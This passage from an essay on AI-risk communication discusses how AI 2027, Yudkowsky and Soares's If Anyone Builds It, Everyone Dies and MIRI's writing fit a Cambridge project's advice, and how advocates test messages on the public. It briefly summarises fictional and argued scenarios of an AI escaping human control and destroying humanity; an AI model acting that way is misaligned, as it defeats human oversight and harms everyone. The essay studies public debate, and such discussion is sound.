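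*AI 2027* is in several ways what the narratives team had asked for. Its AIs are software, its two endings show that people have a choice, and it gives clear models of possible futures, which the team had concluded from climate science can help a debate. But it can sound too confident. Each added detail makes a story easier to imagine but less likely to come true exactly as told, and a year in the title sounds like a prediction. People who only hear the title won't know that some of its authors expected the decisive advances somewhat later than 2027. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* calls it speculative science fiction.

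The scenario also shows why Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's advice is so hard to follow. Its leaders keep going, against their better judgement, because they believe they would otherwise "catastrophically lose to China". This is a very effective warning about racing, but an official who finishes the scenario might decide that AI is powerful enough to be worth winning whatever the consequences. The *Nature* editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, available from the AI Now Institute, makes this objection to extinction warnings in general, arguing that the image of an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to own it. The objection is serious, but it concerns what the warnings might cause, and describing a dangerous technology as weak doesn't make it safer. Advocates can say that nobody wins the race, as in the scenario's "Race" ending.

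Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) took less care to sound moderate. They called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its middle part tells the story of an AI named Sable that escapes human control and destroys humanity. Yudkowsky had been publishing the book's argument since at least 2008, so the Cambridge project isn't needed to explain it.

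*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contradicts the project's advice more openly than the other two. Most researchers think the outcome in the title is possible but unlikely, which the title alone doesn't convey. Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly reply that they do believe it, and that adding a polite "may" would misrepresent them. Advice to be clear about uncertainty is easy to apply when experts are about equally uncertain. Here a few are nearly certain, and the honest course is probably to state their view at full strength and also say how many disagree. MIRI's other writing is equally firm. *The Problem*, which Oldenburg and Papyshev analysed, warns that a misaligned superintelligence would wipe out humanity "either directly or as a side-effect", and calls for an international "off switch" that could halt development.

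Such language is a change in parts of the movement since 2018. The Future of Life Institute's myths page had compared safety research to home insurance, a modest expense that is justified as long as the risk is more than negligible. In 2023 the institute asked whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization" and called for work on the largest models to stop. The timing is consistent with the project having had an influence, but the change runs against the project's warnings about fear, and AI's progress in between is an obvious cause.

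### Choosing messages by experiment

More recently, advocates have begun testing their messages on the public before using them. Trippenbach and colleagues and Social Change Lab both did so, and messages about extinction did badly. Political campaigns choose their messages this way, and these groups had a practical reason to do the same because they wanted voters to pressure governments.

The results agree with some of the Cambridge advice, because the narratives team also wanted stories about AI in everyday life. But the team wanted people to understand AI better, and a message can do well in a trial without improving anyone's understanding. If a trial measures willingness to sign a petition, an exaggerated claim about children will score higher than an accurate one if it brings in more signatures.

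An advocate who thinks extinction is the main danger may learn that talking about data centres recruits more supporters. Switching to that message may get him the regulation he wants, but if his supporters later discover that noise and electricity bills were never his real concern, they will have good reason to distrust him. Researchers could test this by telling participants why an advocate had chosen his message and seeing whether it still persuaded them.
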